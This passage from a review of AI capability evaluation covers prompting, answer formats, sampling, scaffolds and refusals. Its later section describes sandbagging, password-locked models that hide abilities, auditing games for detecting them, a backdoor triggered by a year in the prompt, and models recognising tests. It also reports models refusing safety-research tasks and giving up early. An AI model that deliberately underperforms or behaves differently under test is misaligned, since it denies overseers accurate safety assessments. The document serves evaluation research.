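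They therefore say that a model can do something if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". Here, "tries" means only that the model's output is best explained as directed at the task. An evaluator can check this by changing the question. A model that is really adding should give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model that was told to say 57 fails the first check because it still says 57.

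This account explains refusals well. Training a model to decline harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries, and may barely change how likely it is to succeed when it does try. The account is less helpful for showing that a model lacks an ability. In Harding and Sharadin's procedure, the evaluator tests several sets of conditions and concludes that the model lacks the ability if none of them works, but their definition allows any set of conditions, including ones the evaluator never thought of.

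They treat prompts and most scaffolds as test conditions that leave the model itself unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so they count the result as a new model. But if the fine-tuning took few resources, they treat its success as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability.

There is some evidence that models learn faster what they already partly know. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model to match medical terms to their reference codes. On each early pass through the data, it learned 21.1 per cent of the codes it already half knew, against 9.7 per cent of the others. But a model can also pick up a simple new habit quickly, so success after a little training at best suggests that the model already had the ability. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation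 Redwood Research, suggests that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could learn to behave harmfully whenever the year 2024 appears in its prompt.

According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), learning from worked examples and learning from rewards can each make an existing behaviour more likely or make a new one possible, so the type of training doesn't show which has happened.

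Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much a model absorbs from its fine-tuning data. They add up the model's prediction errors, in bits, on each training example the first time it is used. Then they subtract the errors the finished model would make on the same number of new examples. Suppose a model's error starts at 1 bit per example and ends at 0.1. If the error drops after ten examples, the model has absorbed 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. If it drops after a thousand, the model has absorbed 900 bits. A small total suggests that the model already had the ability, although a very simple new rule might also need few bits. A model that already has an ability and one that has yet to learn it can have identical scores before fine-tuning.

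The distinction between revealing an ability and creating one is central for someone studying a model as a mind. It matters less for bounding risk, because P(m, A) includes every score that the actor could reach by fine-tuning, whichever way the training worked. It still affects which actors can reach a given score. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to draw out a latent ability, while teaching a missing one takes more information.

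What the score is meant to show also affects which part of a system is worth restricting. Riegler and colleagues planted nine security flaws in a small program and searched for them with a pipeline that combined a very small language model, conventional pattern-matching software and a hand-made set of inputs designed to crash the program. The pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop. Without the hand-made parts, the model pointed to two of the faulty lines and could not trigger any of the flaws. The researchers tested only one program and had tuned the pipeline to it over five versions, so the perfect score means little by itself. But the difference between the two results shows that nearly all the ability was in the conventional software.

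An actor with that pipeline would still find the flaws, so nine is the relevant score for them. But withholding the language model would probably make little difference to them. A developer deciding whether to release the model should therefore also ask what the actor could do without it, or with another model that is already available.

### When a test can give a ceiling

To put an upper bound on the peak, an evaluator needs an elicitation at least as good as anything the actor could devise. If e* is such an elicitation, then s(m, e*) is at least as high as every score in E(A), and so

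s(m, e*) ≥ P(m, A).

A low score under e* would then be evidence of a low peak. The evaluator can use tools that the actor lacks, because overstating what the actor could do is safe for this purpose.

Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as an attempt to estimate an upper limit on the harm a model could do. The developer first chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of hidden security holes a model inserts into a company's code each month. It then builds a similar test task, gets the highest score it can, and uses that score to estimate the limit. If the concern is human misuse, a red team hired to act as attackers stands in for the real actor. If the team is more capable than the actor, its best score can serve as the upper limit.

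Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all the terrorists who might try, and each is probably more skilled. The argument compares people's labour and skills, which is easier than directly judging everything a model might do. It holds only if the test task resembles the real one and the red team has enough time to use its advantage.

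Barnett and Thiergart accept the argument in principle. They think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a state, whose abilities are partly secret. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, but they lose these if someone steals the weights. But a state has little reason to spend heavily on eliciting an attack from a weak model when its own staff could do the work, unless the model makes the attack much cheaper or larger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes at least one developer's policy that ties elicitation effort to the resources of the actors the developer has in mind.

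The red-team argument is much harder to sustain when a model's weights are openly released. While the weights stay on the developer's own servers, the developer can repeat the test whenever someone publishes a better scaffold or training method, and add safeguards if the score rises. The red team can read the same publications as the terrorists, so Redwood Research expects it to stay ahead of them. Once the weights are public, it is too late to add safeguards when the score rises, and the terrorists can already use whatever the rest of the world has built around the model. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could find a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community. With public weights, the ceiling must therefore allow for methods that nobody has invented yet, which the developer can try to forecast but can't test.

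## Giving instructions and checking for full effort

The prompt is the easiest part of elicitation to change. Evaluators can give every model the same prompt or search for the best prompt for each one.

### The same prompt or the best prompt

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured how much this choice matters. They tested six models on seven sets of questions in mathematics, science and medicine, first with the standard prompts of HELM, the benchmarking project that treats all models alike, and then with four alternatives. One kept HELM's instruction but changed the layout, and another also asked the model to reason step by step. The other two used software to test different prompts on practice questions and keep the best one. One of these varied only the worked examples, while the other also varied the instructions.

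With the best prompt for each model, the average score was six points higher than with HELM's prompt. Qwen3 4B, a small open model, gained 12.6 points, while OpenAI's o3 Mini, which was trained to reason before answering, gained only 2.3. The models' ranking changed on five of the seven sets. On medical calculations, o3 Mini scored 34.0 per cent with HELM's prompt and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0. With the best prompt for each, Claude scored 35.3 and o3 Mini 34.7, a difference that chance could easily explain.

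Some of the six points may be luck, because the researchers picked each model's best prompt by its score on the test questions themselves. But luck can't account for much, because the step-by-step prompt alone, with no picking, raised the average from 60.5 to 66.2 per cent, and the search software added almost nothing more. Models that reason without being asked probably have less to gain from a better prompt on questions like these.

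An average over many prompts is closer to typical performance than a score under one fixed prompt, since users word their requests in different ways. A claim about the most a model can do needs the best prompt that the actor could find. Searching for that prompt means that models no longer all get identical instructions, but the evaluator can still standardise the search by allowing every model the same number of tries on the same practice questions, as Aali and colleagues did. Otherwise one model may score higher because its testers searched harder for a good prompt.

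An evaluator who picks the prompt after seeing the results can also pick which model ranks first. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tried about 40 prompts on each of 11 tasks with six small embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. By choosing the right prompts, the researchers could rank any of the six first, including models that came last under the default prompt. The rankings of larger models that write text may be harder to change this way.

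### Wording and answer format

Around 2023 and 2024, several research groups reported that trivial changes in wording could change a model's score a lot. Later work traced much of this effect to how the answers were scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 versions of the instructions for each set. They scored most of the answers twice, once with the usual automatic rules and once by asking another model whether the answer was right.

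On one set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the 12 wordings under the automatic method. That method compared the probabilities the model assigned to the listed options and ignored its written answer. When another model judged the written answers, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. Human markers largely agreed with the judging model. On a set of mathematics problems, where the automatic rules could recognise equivalent expressions, both methods gave stable results.

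Results on single questions can vary a lot with the wording even when the average is steady. The human markers also checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 graduate-level science questions, and the model got the same mark under all 12 wordings on only 52 per cent of them. In a dangerous-capability evaluation with a handful of tasks, one success may be important, so trying several wordings of each task is worthwhile even if the average hardly changes.

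It can matter more whether the model picks from a list of answers or writes its own. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave five models 220 questions in both forms. Most came from safety tests, but some tested only knowledge.

| What the questions test | Safe or correct, choosing from a list | Safe or correct, writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting pressure to agree with the user | 33.7% | 53.3% |
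| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding common false beliefs | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Changing the format also changed the ranking. GPT-5.2 was best at resisting pressure to agree when the models chose from a list, and Claude Opus 4.6 was best when they wrote their own answers. Software read off the chosen letter, while another model judged the written answers, so some of each gap may come from the scoring.

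The models scored nine points lower on general knowledge without the list of answer options. A list lets a model guess or eliminate answers, and some questions make little sense without one. When Gringras removed three questions whose wording referred to the options, the gap in one version of the test shrank from 8.8 points to 6.0. Someone planning an attack has no list that is sure to include the right answer, so a multiple-choice test may overstate how much a model could help them.

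Gringras's main experiment was much larger, with 62,808 responses from six models, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions. It compared direct answers to safety questions with answers produced through three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds each lowered the average share of safe answers by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, which split each question into parts and sent them to the model in separate calls, lowered it by 7.3 points.

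Most of those separate calls left out the listed answers, so the scaffold had changed the format of the question as well as the procedure. Gringras put the list back for a sample of questions. Four of the five models retested recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of what they had lost, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered none. In the smaller experiment on formats, a scaffold that showed the whole question in every call made almost no difference. When choosing from a list, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without the scaffold. When writing their own answers, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it.

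On average, scaffolds therefore had little effect on these scores when the answer format stayed the same, but the averages combine some large changes in opposite directions. On the questions about agreeing with the user, the question-splitting scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The test questions also need only a single reply, which leaves a scaffold little to do. On tasks that require web searches and several steps, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that the choice of scaffold changed one model's score by as much as 28 points.

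The scoring software can be the weakest part of an evaluation. During the project, a faulty search pattern produced a false 48-point gap on the questions about AI, which Gringras discovered by reading the answers next to their scores. An evaluator who gets a surprisingly low score should do the same before trying a new prompt.

### Sampling settings and luck

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely candidate. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely one, so repeated runs give nearly the same text, which makes results easier to reproduce. Aali and colleagues used a temperature of zero, and so did Gringras for the models that allowed it.

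Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine small open models on competition mathematics at temperatures from 0 to 1. A single model's accuracy varied by up to 15 points with temperature. Higher temperatures tended to give better but less consistent results. Temperature 0, the easiest setting to standardise, therefore tends to understate what these models can do.

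Other details of the set-up mattered as well:

- A setting called top-p, which rules out the least likely candidates, moved accuracy by up to 8 points.
- Running the same model on different computers moved it by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several runs.
- Two common testing programs gave one model 22.2 and 17.7 per cent on the same problems, though they agreed on another model.
- Most models did worse when the testers left out the chat template, the standard layout that the model had seen around questions in training.

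Chance also affects these results. One of the tests, from the 2024 AIME competition, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. If a model had a 30 per cent chance of solving each problem, its score would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 8 points. Real models vary somewhat less because they solve some problems nearly every time and others hardly ever. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on a test this small. They also suggest finding the best temperature and top-p for each model, then keeping them fixed across tasks.

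Their retests show why tuning matters for comparisons. OpenRS's developers had reported that their training method produced gains of 10 to 15 per cent over the small DeepSeek model they started from. With tuned settings and ten runs, the original model solved 28.7 per cent of the AIME problems and the three OpenRS versions solved between 28.9 and 31.3 per cent, which is no real difference. A test that understates the original model's ability therefore exaggerates any improvement over it.

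### Worked examples

Testers often put a few solved problems in the prompt to show the model what they want. This was good advice for earlier models, which tended to blurt out an answer unless the examples showed some reasoning first. It can be bad advice now. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, gave primary-school word problems to three small models with and without worked examples:

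| | Problem only | Best result with examples written by people | Problem plus "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral, trained for mathematics | 83.8% | 74.2% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3.1, a general model | 67.3% | 80.3% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5, a general model with stronger reasoning | 88.6% | 87.6% | 90.9% |

The examples helped Llama a lot but lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points. Pushkin and colleagues think that Mathstral already reasons in its own way and does worse when it has to copy another style. Another of their results supports this. When the examples were Mathstral's own correct solutions, its score rose to 83.6 per cent, almost exactly its score without examples.

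The experiment also produced an extreme case of scoring that understated a model's ability to do sums. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen2.5 got 3.0 per cent when the scoring program accepted only answers laid out like the example, and 86.9 per cent when the researchers asked it to restate its final answer as a number and marked that number.

Other studies of worked examples give mixed results. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) put errors into the examples and found that the scores of three Qwen2.5 models mostly held up, which suggests that the models made little use of them. But *Symbolic or Numerical?* (2025) reports that carefully chosen examples still improved the physics scores of advanced reasoning models. On algebra problems, *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that gains levelled off at about ten examples and that scores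 usually fell with more than 50. Testing a model with and without examples takes two runs, but it is more reliable than guessing whether examples will help.

### Effort in people

Good instructions don't help if the examinee doesn't try. Clinicians cannot observe effort directly, so they add performance validity tests. These look hard, but almost anyone who tries will pass, including most people with brain injuries. In a typical version, the examinee sees 50 simple drawings and then picks out each one from a pair. Most patients with real memory problems still get nearly all of them right, although people with severe dementia may fail despite trying. A poor result casts doubt on the other scores from that session.

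A very low score is even more informative. Someone who had forgotten every drawing and guessed would get about 25 right. Guessing produces a score of 15 or lower only about once in 300 attempts, so an examinee with that score probably recognised many of the drawings and chose the wrong ones on purpose.

In *Computerized Neuropsychological Assessment Devices*, written on behalf of two American professional academies, Bauer, Iverson and colleagues (2012) called for effort checks in computerised tests as well. An examiner in the room may notice that a patient is upset or has lost interest, but nobody will notice if the test runs unattended. The same is true of an AI evaluation that runs thousands of trajectories overnight if nobody reads them afterwards.

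Clinicians use validity tests to find people who are barely trying, but psychologists disagree about how much trying harder would raise an ordinary examinee's score. In *Role of Test Motivation in Intelligence Testing* (2011), Angela Duckworth and colleagues combined experiments in which 2,008 people took intelligence tests, some with a reward for doing well. Rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points, and the effect was larger for people who initially scored low. In *Effort Impacts IQ Test Scores in a Minor Way* (2022), Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac ran three experiments with 1,201 adults and paid some of them for good results. They estimated an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, about 2.5 IQ points, which was not statistically significant in any one experiment.

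Both results could be right for the people each one tested. Adults who volunteer for a study may already be trying fairly hard, so paying them makes little difference, while a bored schoolchild may be able to try much harder. Even the higher estimate is only about a third of the gain people made by repeating the digit symbol test ten times. Among healthy adults who cooperate, lack of practice probably lowers scores more than lack of effort does.

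### Refusing, giving up and holding back

An AI model may refuse a task, start it and give up early, or deliberately do worse than it can. All three lower the score, but evaluators need a different remedy for each.

Refusals are usually easy to see, and they can ruin a result. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 15 of the other 60. Its score is 15 per cent if refusals count as failures and 25 per cent if the evaluator leaves them out. If it had attempted every task, it might have solved from 15 to 55. Reporting refusals separately lets the reader see this range. Software that counts refusals by searching for typical phrases can mistake a long, cautious answer for a refusal. Gringras found that counting refusals by keyword, instead of having a model judge the responses, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

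Evaluators avoid the problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has learned to comply with every request instead of turning down harmful ones. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* explains that evaluators need such versions because ordinary models often refuse questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons. The AI company Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability required, and the fully trained version refused. The refusal is evidence that the safeguard works, while the helpful-only result is evidence about what would happen if somebody got round it. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version in an influence-campaign test of Mythos 5.1.

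Outside evaluators may have access only to the version of a model that the public will use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused some of the work. When a model refuses, evaluators can't tell how it would have done the work.

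Giving up early is harder to notice. A model may stop after a few attempts and label the task impossible, or submit half an answer with most of its token limit unused. Some attempts end with a question. Gringras reread a sample of general-knowledge answers that had been marked wrong and found that some were requests for missing information. A real user would have replied, but the test had nobody to do so. Evaluators can find such cases by comparing the tokens used with the limit and reading the shortest failed trajectories. They can then add an instruction to keep going, or a reply telling the model to use its best judgement, and see whether the score rises. An attempt that ran out of tokens needs a higher limit instead.

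Deliberately holding back, which researchers call sandbagging, is the hardest of the three to rule out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* warns that models that underperform during testing could lead to incorrect safety assessments and policy decisions. A model might sandbag because it has aims of its own, because someone trained it to, or because ordinary safety training had that unintended effect.

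A model that can tell tests from real use can more easily hold back only in tests. For people, knowing that they are being tested is one of the conditions for maximum performance. For a model, the same knowledge could raise or lower performance. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour, but Anthropic considers the trend worth watching.

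A performance validity test has no exact counterpart for AI. An evaluator can include easy tasks that a weaker model solves, and if a newer model fails them, there is probably a problem with its effort or with the set-up. Passing them is weaker evidence of full effort, because a model could try hard at the easy tasks and still hold back on the dangerous ones. Evaluators therefore need a method that works on the dangerous tasks themselves, and the best candidate so far is fine-tuning.

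### Models trained to hide an ability

To test whether a method recovers a hidden ability, researchers need a model whose real ability they know. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper from the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, creates such models by training them to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers can use the password to measure the model's real ability, then remove it and test how much of that ability each method recovers.

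On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone recovered the hidden ability, but steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs, did not. The ability to write code was harder to recover. In models trained with the researchers' new method of hiding abilities more firmly, only fine-tuning restored it. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever the evaluator has the access to do it, and their results suggest that combining methods also helps. A prompt that works on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence that prompting will also work for a cyberattack, which is much more like writing code.

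Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the exercise more realistic by including honest models. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to do worse than they could on certain tests, and another team tried to identify them. In the first round, the second team could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity, and it judged one of the five correctly. In the second round it could also fine-tune the models, but it still judged only two correctly, fewer than expected from tossing a coin.

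Identifying the models that had been holding back was much harder than restoring their performance. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored it fully in every case, but it also improved some of the other models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. That ambiguity hardly matters for estimating a ceiling, which includes any score that the actor could reach by the same fine-tuning.

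The kind of fine-tuning made a big difference. Training the models not to refuse did not restore their scores, and neither did training them on demonstrations of tasks where they had not been holding back. A helpful-only version of a model therefore fixes refusals but gives little assurance that the model is trying its best. Taylor and colleagues warn that training only against open refusals might teach a model to underperform quietly instead.

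It is unclear whether any of this applies to a model that nobody trained to hold back. Neuropsychologists have a similar problem, because they often check their validity tests on healthy volunteers asked to fake an impairment, who may fake differently from claimants with money at stake. Taylor and colleagues think their models may have been easier to restore than models that hold back in pursuit of some aim, in which case the success with one demonstration is too encouraging. Their models may also have been harder to identify than ones that reason about what they are doing, because such reasoning can reveal that a model is holding back. If so, the second team's poor results are too discouraging. The study used ten deliberately prepared models and one team of investigators, too few to estimate how often either outcome would occur.

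The tests also had clear right answers, and the investigators could get their demonstrations from a more capable model. A developer testing its most advanced model may have no stronger model to use, so its own experts have to write the demonstrations. They can do this for a task that a skilled person can finish in an afternoon, but not for an attack that nobody on the team knows how to carry out.

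## Choosing tools and the program that runs the model

On a task with many steps, even a willing and well-prompted model is limited by its scaffold, which most recent papers call a harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of AI agents on medical tasks, says the scaffold controls what the model sees, how its actions are carried out and when the attempt ends. A fault in any of these can make a capable model fail.

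### Three designs for one task

Suppose a spreadsheet lists 30 paintings in an exhibition and the museum that lent each one. The model has to find which museum opened first and reply with only its name. It must read the file, look up the opening dates on the web and compare them.

The simplest common scaffold is ReAct, a loop of acting and observing. The model chooses one action, such as opening the spreadsheet, the scaffold adds the result to the conversation, and the loop repeats until the model submits an answer. This design handles unexpected results well because the model can change its approach after each one. But no step requires the model to check that it has looked up every museum. The conversation also keeps growing, and after dozens of web pages it may not fit in the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The scaffold must then shorten the conversation,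 perhaps losing some dates, or end the attempt.

A planner with an executor separates planning from acting. In the version Starace tested, the model first writes a detailed plan without using tools and restates the required answer format. The same model then receives the plan in a fresh conversation and carries it out with tools. Having a list to follow makes it less likely to skip a museum. However, the model writes the plan before seeing the spreadsheet, so if the plan says to sort a column of opening dates that the file doesn't have, the executor has to depart from the plan.

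A design with several roles can add a check. In Starace's planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model first lists the next steps as planner, then carries them out with tools as actor, and then judges the answer as rater. If the rater rejects the answer, it gives a reason and the cycle starts again. The rater may detect that two museums are missing. But the rater and the actor are the same model, so the rater may repeat the actor's mistake and approve a wrong answer. It may also reject a right one.

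Triframe, a scaffold from the AI testing organisation METR, gives copies of the model different roles before each action. One copy suggests a strategy, several propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated proposal.

Extra roles and agents also use tokens. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with teams on fixed computing budgets. One kind of team did 9.2 per cent better at finding information on the web, where agents can search in parallel. On planning tasks, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. Several agents could easily share out the 30 museums, but they would probably find it harder to share a cyberattack in which each step depends on what the last one uncovered.

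### Large gaps on research questions

Starace compared the three scaffold designs on GAIA, a set of questions much like the one about the museums. Starace pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. Each of five models attempted 139 questions three times with each scaffold. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error. The table shows the share of correct answers on the 86 harder questions, excluding runs spoiled by a particular software fault.

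| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner and executor | Gap between best and worst, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 |

With ReAct, Opus scored 21 points below GPT-5.5. With the planner-actor-rater scaffold, it scored six points above.

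Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions this held for the three Claude models, with gaps between scaffolds of 25 points for Haiku, the weakest, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions it failed, because Opus had the largest gap. The prediction that a planner with an executor would do best on questions with attached documents also failed, although only 16 questions had them.

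The study has three weaknesses that affect how to read the 28-point gap.

The first is that Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which they think at length before acting, mainly to control costs. A written plan may make up for some of the missing reasoning, so the two planning designs may have had an advantage that they would lose in normal use. Liu and Han (2026) found a similar pattern in programming scaffolds in *What Does a Harness Buy?* Switching off reasoning lowered a small Qwen model's score by 11 points in the simplest scaffold and slightly raised it in the two more elaborate ones. The test had only 45 tasks, so the 11-point drop amounts to five tasks.

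The tools also differed. ReAct had a web browser that the model had to navigate page by page, while the other two designs had a search tool and a text editor. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with nine for planner-actor-rater and six for planner and executor. The browser may explain some of that difference.

The two planning designs had identical tools, so comparing them is cleaner. On the harder questions, their scores differed by about one point for Opus, three for Sonnet, four for GPT-5.5, 11 for Gemini and 26 for Haiku. The failed prediction fits the Claude results much better when the tools are the same.

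The software fault affected only Claude models in the two planning designs. Anthropic's servers returned an error code that Anthropic's own software library could not read, so 314 runs ended early. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus on the harder questions is 14 points. If they are left out, the gap is 28 points, but that assumes Opus would have done as well on them as on the rest. Many of them were probably long attempts at difficult questions, since the fault tended to occur after the scaffold had cut older material from the conversation. The true gap for these set-ups is therefore likely between 14 and 28 points.

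### Small gaps on programming tasks

Anthropic and OpenAI sell programming scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, that they have tuned to their own models. Many programmers therefore expected these products to outperform the general-purpose scaffolds that evaluators use. In February 2026 METR tested this by measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, often 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled person needs.

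METR compared the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. To see how far chance could explain any difference, it randomly resampled the results many times and recalculated the time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the resamples, while Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent. The second figure hints that Codex was worse than Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant. The test could still have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

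METR raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens per attempt in case too few tokens had limited its performance, but the time horizon barely changed. The choice of scaffolds for comparison may have mattered more. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so each product was compared with the better of METR's two scaffolds for its model.

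The transcripts also suggest that products built for use with a person may work less well when they run alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more work, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once reached the last step of its plan, realised its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks extra instructions not to give up early might have helped moderately.

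Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, also found that scores differed little between scaffolds. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source scaffolds. Depending on the scaffold, Qwen solved 48 to 50 per cent of the tasks and MiniMax 38 to 46 per cent. With so few tasks, even MiniMax's eight-point gap could be chance. The researchers also used nearly the same model instructions in all three scaffolds, which removed one of the usual differences between scaffolds.

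The scaffolds differed far more in token use than in score. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The scaffolds also failed in different ways, whichever model they ran. Attempts in Goose tended to stop when the model was stuck, OpenHands often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. An evaluator with a fixed token budget could run many more attempts with Goose, which might matter more than a difference of a few points in first-attempt score.

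Liu and Han measured how much a score changes when the same scaffold is run twice, which none of the evidence above shows. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and a very simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software faults. On the 45 hardest tasks, running the same set-up again typically changed the outcome of 13 per cent of them. Changing the scaffold also changed 13 per cent, while changing the model changed 26 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the study, solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

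Older results on the same benchmark look very different. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored about 33 per cent with a simple scaffold. The best public entry using that model had reached 62.2 per cent. The comparison was not controlled, because the simple scaffold stopped after 50 messages, while top entries tended to use more computation and prompts written for this benchmark, such as separate instructions for finding the fault and for writing tests.

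The gap seems to have narrowed since. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent scaffolds, gives a range of 33.6 to 53.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in several scaffolds, and 73.2 to 77.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The later range covers fewer scaffolds and mixes two models, so the comparison is rough. Still, newer models probably do much of the work that elaborate scaffolds did in 2024.

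### Why the findings differ

The answer depends partly on the type of task. For programming tasks, a shell, where the model can type commands to the computer, is enough for almost everything, and current models can already use one. They also correct themselves without much help. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 192 occasions when something went wrong during command-line tasks, and the model started the response itself in 180 of them. A scaffold that prompts such a model to plan and check its work may therefore add little.

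But the type of task can't explain everything, because Li and colleagues found large gaps on command-line tasks too. On 63 difficult tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the OpenHands scaffold and 19 in the PI scaffold. GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI, so which model scored higher depended on the scaffold. The researchers ran each combination only once, but chance is very unlikely to explain Claude Opus 5's difference of 17 tasks. If a rerun changes about 13 per cent of outcomes, as Liu and Han found on other tasks, it would change about eight of these 63, some for the better and some for the worse.

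Tool access is a second reason. A missing tool matters most when no other tool can do its job. Liu and Han tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code without the file-editing tools and, separately, without the shell. Both times, the number of tasks it completed was within one of its normal result, presumably because it used the remaining tools instead. In the GAIA study, the browser and the search tool were less interchangeable, at least for the Claude models.

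Sometimes the model fails to find the substitute. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on everyday office and computing work. For nine of the models, average scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. In the Goose transcripts that the researchers inspected, Qwen tried 69 times to call tools that did not exist, nearly always to read a file. Goose has no tool for reading text files, but other models read them through its shell.

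A scaffold may also suit one family of models better than another. The developer's own product is a sensible guess, but not always the best choice. Opus 5 got its highest score with Claude Code on two of the three sets of tasks that Li and colleagues used, and with OpenHands on the third. GPT-6 Astra didn't get its highest score with Codex on any of the three. *SciWorkBench* (2026) also found that whether Claude Code or Codex did better on scientific work depended on the model and the field.

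The largest differences can come from a broken wrapper, the code that connects a scaffold to the test. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 350 software repairs with two versions of this code. The model solved 19.3 per cent with a minimal version and 71.2 per cent with a complete one. With the minimal version, the scoring software could not apply 69 per cent of the submitted changes to the program. The complete version collected the changes directly from the edited files, whatever the model wrote in its final message. An evaluator who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the model was bad at programming.

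Stronger models are probably less sensitive to their scaffolds on average. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76, contrary to Starace's result on the harder GAIA questions. But even the highest-scoring model in Yao's study, GPT-5.6 Sol, varied by nine points in the share of tasks it completed in full. The 17-task difference for Opus 5 also shows that an evaluator can't assume the choice of scaffold will matter little for a particular strong model.

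Rankings may be more stable than scores, though the evidence is indirect. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested whether results on some of a benchmark's tasks can predict results on all of them. It used published results from eight benchmarks, in which each entry was a model in a particular scaffold. For scaffolds that were new to the method, its predictions still put about 90 per cent of pairs in the right order, but they explained about 65 per cent of the variation in scores instead of 90.

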